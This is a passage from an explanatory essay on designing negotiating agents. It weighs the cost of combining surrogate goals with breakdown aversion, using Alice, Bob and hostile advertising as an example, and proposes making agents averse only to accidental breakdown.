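If a scheme worked 90 percent of the time, there would be no reason to use the softer agent in most commercial disputes. But the softer agent would still be justified in a war that could destroy far more than the disputed territory is worth, because the scheme would fail 10 percent of the time.

Using both protections together has a drawback, because a surrogate goal works only if the agent treats both kinds of threat alike. An agent that is very averse to hostile advertising must therefore be just as averse to burning money. In the first example, Bob would lose $380 on average with a breakdown-averse agent that has a surrogate goal, compared with $280 with an ordinary agent that has the same goal. He would lose the extra $100 to avoid fires that would not have hurt him. If the designer made the agent averse only to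 the advertising, Alice would go back to threatening to advertise.

The designer can limit this loss by making the agent averse to accidental breakdown but not to breakdown that the counterpart threatens. For example, the agent could avoid last-minute offers, check that the counterpart received its messages, and ask for more time before a deadline, without conceding more readily. This works when the counterpart cannot control the risk of an accident. If the counterpart can raise that risk and offer to lower it in return for a concession, the agent faces a threat again.
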